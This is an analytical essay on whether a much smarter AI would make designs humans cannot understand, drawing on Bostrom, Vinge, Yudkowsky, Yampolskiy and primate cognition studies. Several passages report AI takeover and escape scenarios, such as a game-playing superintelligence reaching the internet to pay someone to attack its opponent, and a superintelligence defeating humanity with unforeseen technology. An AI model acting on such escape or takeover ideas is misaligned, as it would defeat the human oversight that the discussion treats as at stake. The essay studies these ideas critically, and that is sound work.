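# Whether greater intelligence implies designs beyond human comprehension

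## What does "beyond human comprehension" mean?

Forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence often claim that a machine far more intelligent than people would make things people could not understand. They usually argue that humans make things chimpanzees cannot understand, and that AI may come to exceed humans by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees, so AI will make things humans cannot understand.

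The writer Tim Urban gave the best-known popular version of this argument. In a talk reported by the business-school publication Knowledge at Wharton, he asked his audience to imagine explaining to a chimpanzee how they had built a skyscraper, and said that people might be unable even to understand what a superintelligent machine had done. The blog post *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) quotes a stronger version from his writing, in which he pictures intelligence as a staircase with a machine two steps above humans. He writes that people would never comprehend what it could do, "even if the machine tried to explain it to us".

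Forecasters care whether this is right because it affects how much say people could keep over what advanced AI does. The computer scientist Conitzer points out in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people who could follow an AI's thinking with a lot of effort and help could still contribute usefully to decisions, but if the AI's options fit no human concept, people would find it hard even to give it sensible instructions.

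### The inference, premise by premise

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to use information to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A design is any worked-out solution to a problem, such as a device, a program, a plan or a proof. A cognitive gap is a difference between two minds in what they can learn, represent, remember and work out. A design gap is a difference in the quality or kind of designs that two minds or groups can produce.

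With these terms, the inference runs as follows:

1. Humans make things that chimpanzees cannot understand, even when someone tries to show them. (Empirical.)
2. The cognitive gap between the two species is the reason. (Empirical.)
3. AI may come to exceed humans in cognitive ability by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees. (Empirical, though "by as much" needs a meaning first, and finding one is a conceptual matter.)
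4. A cognitive gap that wide brings a wide design gap with it. (Empirical.)
5. Whether one mind can understand another's designs depends on the width of the gap between them, and not on what the weaker mind is already able to do. (Mainly conceptual.)

Conclusion: if AI comes to exceed humans by that much, it will make things that humans cannot understand.

The conclusion needs its "if" because Premise 3 is only that AI *may* get so far ahead. It does not follow that AI *will* make incomprehensible things. Premise 5 usually goes unstated, but the argument needs it. Someone could accept all the claims about chimpanzees and still hold that humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, because humans have language and writing and can work through an explanation one step at a time. On that view, a being could be far more intelligent than humans and still be able to explain itself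 to them.

Premise 4 can look obvious, partly because of how people define intelligence. The LessWrong entry *general intelligence* supports the premise with an example. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human who looks at both can imagine a gigantic dam with honeycomb reinforcement inside. The human's wider ability to learn makes possible a design that neither animal could reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence as the capability to predict and steer the world, whatever process lies behind it (*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book about superintelligence, If Anyone Builds It). That definition is reasonable for discussing impact, but it makes premise 4 close to true by definition, since designing things well is one of the main ways to steer the world. The argument then depends entirely on premise 3.

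Defining the cognitive gap in terms of the abilities to learn, represent, remember and work things out leaves open whether greater intelligence implies designs beyond human comprehension. Two minds might differ enormously in these abilities and still produce the same design, because the problem has no better solution. Tic-tac-toe is the standard example. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, part of an online reference work on AI safety, notes that people can explore the game completely, so extra thinking gives no advantage. How many practical problems resemble tic-tac-toe is an empirical question.

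The phrase "by as much" in premise 3 makes sense only if chimpanzees, humans and machines all sit on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is such a scale. Any single score for a system's cognitive abilities would depend on how much weight each type of task was given. Equally defensible weights would give very different scores, and nothing would settle which was correct. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with surprising errors even where it does best.

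This objection only partly applies to a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because a system that is ahead in virtually every domain is ahead under almost any weighting. But the size of its lead is still undefined. If Anyone Builds It's *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?* points to things humans have done and chimpanzees have not, which establishes that a large gap exists but doesn't supply a unit to measure it in. Defining AI as ahead "by as much" once it grasps things that no human can learn to grasp would assume the conclusion.

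### Which kind of superintelligence the inference needs

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks that can be broken into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster or better at the ones they can do. Bostrom explains this last form by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals.

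The inference from greater intelligence to incomprehensible designs requires thinking of a higher quality, not just more speed or more minds. A speed superintelligence might do a thousand years of an engineer's thinking in a week, but a human engineer could have taken each step. A human could therefore follow any part of that thinking, though not all of it in one lifetime. Much the same is true of a collective of human-like minds. The comparison with chimpanzees is meant to show a difference in quality. It rests on the assumption that a chimpanzee who thought a thousand times faster, or a troop a thousand times larger, would still not understand a skyscraper.

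This matters because much of the case for expecting superintelligence is about speed and numbers. *Superintelligence 5* lists among the advantages of digital minds components ten million times faster than neurons and room for many more of them than fit in a skull. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise argues that artificial systems could very likely think much better than people, because the brain has limits that include its cell count, energy supply, signaling speed and memory. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute, which combines better hardware, greater spending and more efficient algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough in principle to run more AI instances than there are people for each instance running today.

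Growth on that scale could produce superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues describe it, a system more capable than large organizations of humans. One of their four routes to it is a large collective of AI agents. Extrapolating compute does not show whether such a system would also think in ways that humans cannot. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so a merely fast one might build one of higher quality. I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1965, in which machines design ever better machines, would be a similar process. Relying on such a process adds a step to the inference from more compute to thinking beyond human ability, and that step needs its own evidence.

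### Four things "cannot understand" can mean

A design is *unforeseen* if people would not have thought of it but can follow it once shown. The LessWrong entry *strong uncontainability* gives air conditioning as an example. A tenth-century person who wanted a cooler house might suggest building it somewhere colder, or leading a stream through the living room. They would not think of an air conditioner. Even the exact blueprint would not look like a solution to them, because the machine uses a relation between pressure and temperature that they had never heard of.

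Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the same case to define a "strong" form of the idea, in which an agent can win with options that people did not imagine and would not understand if they glimpsed them in advance. Such options can still be comprehensible. The medieval householder lacks a fact about gases, which a patient teacher with a working air conditioner could explain. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that people cannot predict a mind smarter than their own. His argument is also about foresight, and leaves open how much people could understand afterwards.

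A design is *not yet understood* if people know that it works, or that it is correct, but nobody can yet explain why. For example, people made and used fire long before anyone knew the chemistry of combustion. People can later come to understand such a design without any change in the human brain.

Cases like fire depend on the difference between checking a result and understanding it. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) uses the same difference to make an argument about superintelligence. Its example is a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first dismissed the move as a mistake and later saw that it had been decisive. The paper argues that it is easy to see that a strategy won, but understanding the strategy requires breaking it into steps that are each small enough for a human mind, and this may be impossible for some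 strategies. The AlphaGo move is weak evidence that such strategies exist, since the experts' first reaction shows only that they had not foreseen it. Still, whether a design can be broken into such steps is a useful criterion, because it would separate designs that nobody has explained from those that no human could explain.

A design is *incomprehensible in practice* if no human could follow it in a lifetime, even with explanations and tools. The nearest everyday candidate is a mortgage decision made by a computer. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) imagines a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about an applicant. The lender can explain a refusal by naming the one or two facts that counted most, which leaves out the rest, or it can print out the whole network, which wouldn't help the applicant. A determined analyst might still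 make some sense of a hundred facts, but large networks base each decision on billions of factors, and reading three billion numbers at one a second, without sleeping, would take about 95 years. Yampolskiy adds that anyone could in principle convert such a network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read but still not understand.

Whether the network is incomprehensible in practice, or only not yet understood, depends on what counts as an explanation. Yampolskiy asks for one that is 100% accurate, but hardly any explanation would pass that test. An engineer can explain why a bridge stands up without accounting for every grain in the concrete, and nobody concludes that bridges are beyond human comprehension. A more sensible standard is that someone understands a design if they know why it works well enough to predict what would happen if part of it changed. A short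 explanation can meet this standard while leaving out most of the detail, and a long printout does not prove that no short explanation exists.

A design is *incomprehensible in principle* if no human could follow it, however much time, memory or help they had. Nobody can give an example on request. Conitzer makes this point about options that humans could not have dreamed of, which he cannot list because he is human. He writes about ants instead. In one of his stories, humans who get satisfaction from defending ants set up vast anteater farms to have more anteaters to kill, and the ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is. In another, a fungus is destroying the colonies, and the humans find it impossible to explain infectious disease to the ants.

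A human equivalent would have to meet two conditions. The design would have to work demonstrably, so that people had reason to think there was something to understand. There would also have to be positive grounds for thinking that no explanation exists in steps a human can follow. A long record of failed attempts to explain it would not be enough, because attempts to explain fire also failed for most of history before one succeeded.

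Urban's wording commits him to one of the stronger senses, because he describes things that people could never comprehend, even if the machine explained them. A machine-made design is therefore not an example of what he predicts just because it is surprising or unexplained. Speed and numbers alone might make a design incomprehensible in practice by making it too long. A design would be incomprehensible in principle only if its maker were capable of a kind of thinking that humans lack.

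### One person's understanding and a community's

No single person understands a modern airliner. Most of the specialists who know why the turbine blades survive the heat do not know the flight-control software, and knowledge of a modern processor is just as scattered. Yet airliners are not mysterious, because somebody understands each part, somebody else understands in less detail how the parts fit together, and each can get reliable answers from the others.

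On a weak reading, the conclusion is that no one person will understand the things AI makes, which is already true of many things people make. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) observes that an individual can learn only a small subset of domains and cannot simply copy abilities from other people, whereas an AI could in theory combine them all. A system that understood a whole airliner would outdo every engineer alive, but engineers might still be able to understand all of its designs collectively. The conclusion is new only if it means that whole communities, with their libraries and instruments, could not understand what AI makes.

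The same goes for the human side of the comparison with chimpanzees. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider as examples of what humans can do, and credits them to people working collectively with inherited culture and technology.

Engineers can divide the work of understanding an airliner because they can study its engine and software mostly separately. If every part of a design affected every other part, so that none made sense alone, the work would be much harder to divide among specialists, and adding more of them might not help.

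Whether people can comprehend a design also depends on how much time they have. Conitzer considers a future in which AI understands every subject at a level that a very talented person could only just reach, or almost reach, after a lifetime of study devoted to it, or that people could reach by working together for a few generations. If a design took three generations to work through, no individual could understand it in practice by working alone, but the community eventually would. These people would still be far better off than the ants, but Conitzer sees no clear reason to believe that AI would stop so close to the human level.

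## If we cannot predict a smarter mind, can we still understand what it makes?

People who argue that we could not understand a superior mind often start from the claim that we could not predict one. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is the classic statement of that claim. Vinge argued that other animals often solve new problems no faster than natural selection does, while humans can be thousands of times faster because they try things out in their heads first. He expected machines that ran such trials much faster to bring a change as great as the one that set humans apart from the lower animals. He used "the Singularity" to name the point at which people would have to discard their existing models of the world.

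Part of Vinge's evidence came from his own trade, science fiction. Its writers had once set their unimaginable civilizations millions of years in the future, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" much nearer to the present. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes a passage in which Vinge recalls trying to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied that Vinge couldn't write it and neither could anyone else. But a novelist has to invent the superhuman character's ideas, whereas people living alongside a real superhuman mind would only have to understand them.

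Vinge also made a claim about understanding. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his essay on an email list for futurists, where he restated his position. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The human mind had been flexible enough to absorb earlier technology, he argued, but this change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge was only saying that big changes would come once superhumans existed. Vinge's claim rests on the comparison with animals, and our inability to predict a smarter mind does not support it by itself.

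### Why nobody can predict every move

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, turned Vinge's observation into an argument. Arbital sets it out using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov:

1. Suppose that a person could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. That person could make the predicted moves in their own games.
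3. They would then play as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue plays better than they do.

Conclusion: in at least some positions, the person cannot predict Deep Blue's move.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion is limited. Many chess moves are obvious, such as recapturing a piece, so a club player might guess most of Deep Blue's moves and still lose because of the few they missed. The argument also applies only to people who predict moves by their own thinking. Someone with a second copy of the program could predict every move by running it, without working out any of the moves themselves.

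Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents much the same reasoning as a proof of impossibility. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof works only if "accurately" means every time, so it doesn't rule out a person who is usually right. Yampolskiy accepts that people could predict better than chance, and he treats incomprehensibility as a related but separate matter.

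He also cites theorems from computer science, such as Rice's theorem, under which no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given kind of behavior. This applies to unintelligent programs as much as to intelligent ones, so it is no evidence of a gap between human and machine intelligence. People can also still work out what many particular programs will do.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make 100% safe AI impossible, which goes further than his proof. People can sometimes guarantee a limit on what a program does without predicting what it does within that limit. Programmers can make sure a chess engine plays only legal moves even if they can't predict which ones it will play. Setting such limits on a superintelligence acting in the wider world would be far harder, but the proof doesn't show that it is impossible.

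### Why people can still predict who will win

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a weak chess player watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player would guess the same next move for either of them, whichever looks best to a weak player. But the weak player believes Kasparov is stronger, and so expects him to win. Similarly, someone whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the friend's turns but expects to arrive.

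Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to distinguish predicting a chess player's moves from predicting who will win. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, its human opponent writes down how likely they think each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The opponent then has the same expectations about the next move from either program, but should think they are much more likely to win against RandomBlue.

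Deep Blue picks a move only if its estimate of that move's expected value is higher than its estimate for every other legal move. So if its human opponent had thought the move unlikely, the choice is evidence that the move is better than they had realized, and they should expect to do worse in the game. A surprising move from RandomBlue, by contrast, is probably just a bad one.

A forecaster can predict the winner only if they know what the stronger player is trying to achieve, and the odds depend on the size of the skill gap. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports a rating of about 1100 on the international scale, which implies a 1 in 500 chance of beating a master rated 2200 and a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853. Even a skilled player can't force a win from a drawn position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t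 need to be)* describes a line of play in which a strong engine gave weight to its extra material, but checking the line move by move showed that it led only to a draw.

Within those limits, even a very weak mind can predict some things about a smarter one. In an exchange with colleagues, Hal Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including humans. This sometimes saves them from capture, though they don't know why a human might want one. Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Someone could be right about that without understanding any of the machinery.

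### Options that people do not have in mind

Yudkowsky calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when people cannot hold all of its options in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within a game but easily containable in the wider world, where the novice knows it won't knock the pieces over.

Arbital notes that a program less competent than people overall might still surprise them by searching a part of the problem that they handle badly. This counts against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence. A run of surprising designs is therefore not in itself evidence of a smarter mind.

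In tic-tac-toe, the limiting case, extra thinking gives no advantage, so premise 4 of the chess argument is false. But a game's simplicity limits an agent only if the agent can't act outside the game. Arbital points out that the computer running the game is part of the world, so a superintelligent player might turn the computer's circuits into a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

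Strong uncontainability, in which people would not recognize the agent's best solution even if they saw it beforehand, looks most like incomprehensibility. But Arbital limits its example of the medieval householder and the air conditioner to the case where nobody runs the machine or explains how it works.

If somebody did run it, the householder would feel the cold air and know that it worked. The explanation could start with something they had already noticed, such as wet skin feeling cold in a breeze. This happens because water takes in heat as it evaporates. An air conditioner evaporates a liquid inside the house, then compresses the vapor so that it releases that heat outdoors and turns back into liquid. The householder would need longer to learn about electric motors, and much longer to learn enough to build one, but students with the same kind of brain learn these things every year.

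Designs advanced enormously between the tenth century and the twentieth while human intelligence barely changed, so the example can't show how a difference in intelligence affects comprehension. It is better evidence that useful discoveries remain. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that if earlier people were so far behind later members of their own species, the present generation has little reason to think it has found the last of nature's laws. He also quotes the reply that people know some domains very well. They know enough chemistry to rule out turning lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents, however smart the chemist is.

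### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares use the prediction argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they predict that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. They summarize the argument on the book's website in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They could not predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish 17, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal.

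Yudkowsky and Soares's book divides predictions into easy calls and hard calls. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the example of an ice cube in hot water, which everybody knows will melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will end up. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is an easy call that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. How it would do so is a hard call, though they expect it to use technology that people did not know was possible, and they compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns.

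The book's argument requires only that people don't foresee the weapon and learn how it works too late. The design need not be beyond human comprehension. People can lose to a weapon they would have understood after an afternoon's instruction, and many peoples of the Americas later used guns themselves.

Quirk calls the distinction between hard and easy calls a great starting point, but objects that the ice cube example implies the confidence of a natural law. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly choose to. This doubt is about goals, where the comparison with chess is weakest because everybody knows Stockfish's goal. According to the Lawfare review, the book extends the word "wanting" from Stockfish to AI in general, and Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI companies to struggle to steer what their systems want. If nobody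 knows a system's goal, knowing that the system will reach it predicts very little, unless nearly every goal it might have would end badly for people. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nearly every goal would, but Stockfish is not evidence for that belief.

Other reviewers objected to the examples. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thought many of them didn't quite make sense. A critic writing as Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, called the Aztec case an "argument from ignorance". That is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky and Soares are generalizing from what has usually happened when groups with different levels of technology met. But the generalization assumes that a superintelligence would find a comparable amount of undiscovered technology, and the history of the Aztecs can't show how much is left to discover.

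### Following a move after someone has played it

The chess argument fails if "understand" replaces "predict". A person who understood each of Deep Blue's moves after seeing it could not necessarily play as well as Deep Blue, because they would still have to find the next move themselves. It is therefore logically possible for people to understand everything a superior mind did while predicting hardly any of it. Chess puzzles are often like this. A solver may spend an hour failing to find a forced checkmate and then follow the solution in a minute, because checking one line of play takes much less work than choosing it from thousands.

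Professional chess is some evidence that people can learn from a much stronger player. TechSpot puts modern Stockfish at a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above Carlsen's peak, and reports that every serious player now uses engines to prepare openings and review finished games. Masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, and a player can memorize a move without knowing why it is good. But a player can also enter the move they would have preferred into the engine and see how it loses, which can show them what the better move was for.

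People might understand parts of a design without knowing its purpose. Arbital gives the example of discovering a giant alien machine. Superconducting cables inside it would suggest that its builders wanted to move energy efficiently, even if nobody could tell what the energy was for. The example favors this claim because the aliens happen to use components that human engineers already know.

The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives a version of the argument with a chimpanzee who feels safe up a tree because he could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. He might well grasp what a ladder does after watching someone climb one, but no demonstration would teach him how a helicopter flies. Only the helicopter resembles the designs that people are supposed to be unable to comprehend, and its unpredictability doesn't explain why he can't understand it, because he couldn't have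 predicted the ladder either.

Unpredictability and incomprehensibility could still have the same cause. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose its moves but could not predict them, because they could not search nearly as many positions. For some moves, the only full explanation may be that the program examined a billion positions and this move came out best. If no shorter reason exists, nobody could follow the whole justification in a lifetime, even though each step is easy. We can't tell from the chess argument how common such moves are, because the argument would hold even if every move had a one-line explanation.

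## What gives humans their advantage over chimpanzees?

Premise 2 of the inference is that a cognitive gap explains why chimpanzees cannot understand the things humans make. The two species do differ in what they can learn, but few people could explain how a helicopter flies, and nobody could invent one alone from scratch. Some of the human advantage must therefore lie outside the individual brain, and researchers disagree about how much.

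### Brains and neurons

A human brain is roughly three times the size of a great ape's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted neurons in the brains of many species and found that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), it weighs what a primate brain with that many neurons should weigh. The cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and reasoning, has only the share of neurons expected for a primate, and some other primates have a larger share. The human brain stands out only in having more neurons in total than any other primate's. Gorillas and orangutans have about a third as many, according to the review *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

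The total number of neurons can't be all that matters, because elephants have more than humans. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, leaving only about six billion in the rest of the brain. This concentration may reflect some specialization in sensing and movement. Brain size relative to body size is not a reliable guide to cognitive ability either. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that capuchin monkeys and gorillas rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

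So the human brain looks like a larger version of an ordinary primate brain. But neuron counts can't show what the extra neurons do or rule out new wiring among them. To find out, researchers have to compare what humans and apes can do.

### Apes and two-year-olds on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two competing hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children too young for school should be ahead of apes by about the same amount on every kind of task. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from other people and sharing knowledge with them, the children should be ahead mainly on social tasks.

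Researchers gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. None of the participants had seen the tests before, and each spent three to five hours on them over several days. The physical tasks dealt with space, quantities and causes. In one, the participant had to keep track of a hidden reward when its container moved. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. In the social learning task, the participant watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried to solve it.

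| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children's largest lead over the chimpanzees, by far, was in social learning, the only capacity in which The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* reports that they did better. They also did better on four other social tasks and four of the ten physical ones. Some of those physical tasks required them to work out a cause before acting, for example to infer from a noise where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues therefore mention another possibility, that humans are especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, and that other people's thoughts are one kind of hidden cause.

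The tie between apes and children on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on the same tests. Tests that barely separate monkeys from apes could also miss real differences between apes and children.

The children's age is a problem too. Herrmann and colleagues chose it so that schooling could not affect the results, but the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi cite the view that an ape can do anything a human child can do until the child is about three. If so, the children were tested just before they would have pulled ahead. The tests can't show how much of an adult's advantage at physical problems comes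 from a maturing brain and how much from what other people have taught them.

### The chimpanzee who seemed to have a better memory

One famous experiment appeared to show that chimpanzees outperform humans in at least one basic ability. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9 on a touch screen. They then showed five numerals in scattered positions for a fraction of a second before covering them with white squares. The subject had to touch the squares in numerical order.

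Two chimpanzees and nine university students took the same test, in which numerals appeared on a screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The students did worse as the time got shorter, while a young chimpanzee called Ayumu did about equally well at all three durations. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen, he was right about 79% of the time, far more often than any of the students.

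But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and each student had only one. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) found that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students for 15,000 trials at 650 milliseconds. By the end they got 98% and 100% right, and the practice had also improved their performance at 210 milliseconds. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins corrects a 2012 blog post that he had based on Ayumu's videos before he knew about these results.

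One chimpanzee and four practised people are too few to show which species has the better memory. Humans are clearly ahead on other memory tests. When turning over cards to find matching pairs, people can keep track of 12 cards, but chimpanzees and macaques manage fewer than four.

### A new kind of reasoning, or more of the same capacity?

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued in 2008 that humans, unlike other animals, can reason by comparing relations as well as things. For example, seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse requires holding four things in mind and noticing that the first two are related in the same way as the other two. This ability would be very useful in design. An engineer who sees that a blocked pipe and a traffic jam have the same structure can borrow a solution from one for the other.

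Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, object that other animals do have some of this ability. Chimpanzees who have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can solve problems about relations between relations. Crows and their relatives can solve simple ones involving shape, color or size. Children under about four usually need someone to give them a word for the relation, but older children don't. A defender of the 2008 theory could reply that the birds may just be comparing how things look. But it is harder to explain on that theory why a token helps chimpanzees if they have no such reasoning.

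Cantlon and Piantadosi also object to the many theories that attribute human uniqueness to a single ability, such as grammar or inferring what other people are thinking. An adaptation for grammar would not explain tool use, and one for social reasoning would not explain mathematics. They propose instead that humans have a greater information capacity, meaning that their brains can store more information and pass more of it between systems such as memory and attention in a given time. On this theory, other primates have the same basic abilities as humans but less information capacity.

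Cantlon and Piantadosi use the sequence ABAB to explain how more of the same capacity could produce new abilities. Someone who can remember all four letters can notice that AB repeats, store the rule "repeat AB", and use it to continue the sequence indefinitely. Someone who can remember only three letters sees AB or ABA, before AB has repeated, and can only memorize the letters. In computer simulations, a learner needed to remember more than four or five items before it could find rules shorter than the sequences. Analogies and complex sentences also have at least four parts to connect.

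They support this with a theorem from computer science. If a computer's memory is smaller than about log(log *n*) for an input of length *n*, it can recognize only "regular" patterns, which need a fixed amount of memory however long the input is. It can't check, for example, whether every bracket in an arbitrarily long formula has a partner. This is only an analogy for the difference between apes and humans, because the theorem is about memory that grows with the length of the input, and a brain's memory doesn't grow that way. The ABAB example applies more directly, since it needs only a small, fixed difference in memory.

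Large differences in learning speed fit the theory. In one kind of test, a subject sees three objects and finds food under the odd one out. To reach 90% accuracy, monkeys took 3,508 trials, chimpanzees 2,208, children aged three to five 203, and six-year-olds 96. Since the objects are arbitrary pieces of wood, a special adaptation for social life or tool use would explain little of this difference. Some of the children's lead may come from language and experience with puzzles, and Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction helps children learn faster.

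They also describe a project that gave a bonobo and a child similar experience of language from the age of three months. The researchers then followed both for nine months, during which the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he could produce. He could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, but he had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has more items to remember. This suggests that his difficulty was more with memory than with grammar, though the evidence comes from only one bonobo.

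The theory is weakened by the lack of a general measure of information capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity can vary with the task and the kind of information. If researchers can estimate a species' capacity only from how well it does on cognitive tasks, they can't also use that capacity to explain why it does well. Cantlon and Piantadosi call for experiments to test whether capacity causes the differences.

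### What language adds

Many researchers consider language the most important advantage. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) find signs of most components of human intelligence in other animals, including invention and complex inference. The exception they name is complex language. They attribute science and technology to communities of knowledge, in which each person relies on many things that only other people understand, and argue that writing made global communities of this kind possible.

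Language also helps people think by themselves. Someone who knows the word "aunt" doesn't have to work through "sister of a parent" each time, which leaves more of their memory free. Cantlon and Piantadosi therefore think that language and information capacity reinforce each other. But they consider capacity more fundamental, because a child needs a lot of capacity to learn tens of thousands of words, and apes find it hard to learn and remember even individual words. If they are right, language explains much of what humans can do but isn't the original difference between the species.

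### How culture accumulates

Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until it exceeds what one individual could invent. Somebody makes a useful change to a tool or technique, others copy it, and later somebody improves the copy. Researchers compare this to a ratchet because copying keeps a tradition from slipping back between improvements. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) gives splitting the atom as an example. Nobody could work out how to do it in one lifetime without centuries of earlier science.

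A small difference in how accurately people copy can decide whether a technique survives. Suppose a technique has 20 steps and each expert teaches five learners. If a learner gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Each expert then leaves 0.6 successors on average, so the technique dies out. If learners get each step right 99% of the time, the chance rises to 82% and each expert leaves about four successors. The technique then spreads to more people, who might improve it.

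Apes may lose complicated techniques in this way. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, great apes who watch somebody use a tool seem to attend mainly to the result, while children also copy the actions. Copying the actions preserves steps whose purpose the learner doesn't yet understand, so people can use a technique for generations before anybody knows why it works.

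The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human achievement mostly to the sharing of information across communities and generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) agrees and denies that human brilliance comes from innate brainpower. On this view, people seem clever largely because thousands of others have already solved most of their problems.

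### The same brains with different technology

Human brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years, but they have barely changed in the last 50,000. In those 50,000 years, people have gone from stone blades to nuclear reactors. Better brains can't explain much of that progress, so most of it must come from accumulated knowledge and the larger, better-connected populations that knowledge made possible.

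*Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) offers some evidence that people's minds were already much like modern ones by then. It analyzes sequences of signs left by the first hunter-gatherers to reach Central Europe. These sequences and the earliest proto-cuneiform, a record-keeping system that came before writing in Mesopotamia, scored about equally on a statistical measure of how much information they could carry. Proto-cuneiform appeared more than 30,000 years after the hunter-gatherers' signs. The measure gives only an upper limit on what the signs could express, so it doesn't show that the hunter-gatherers used them to keep records. But the result suggests that they could have learned a system like proto-cuneiform if someone had taught them.

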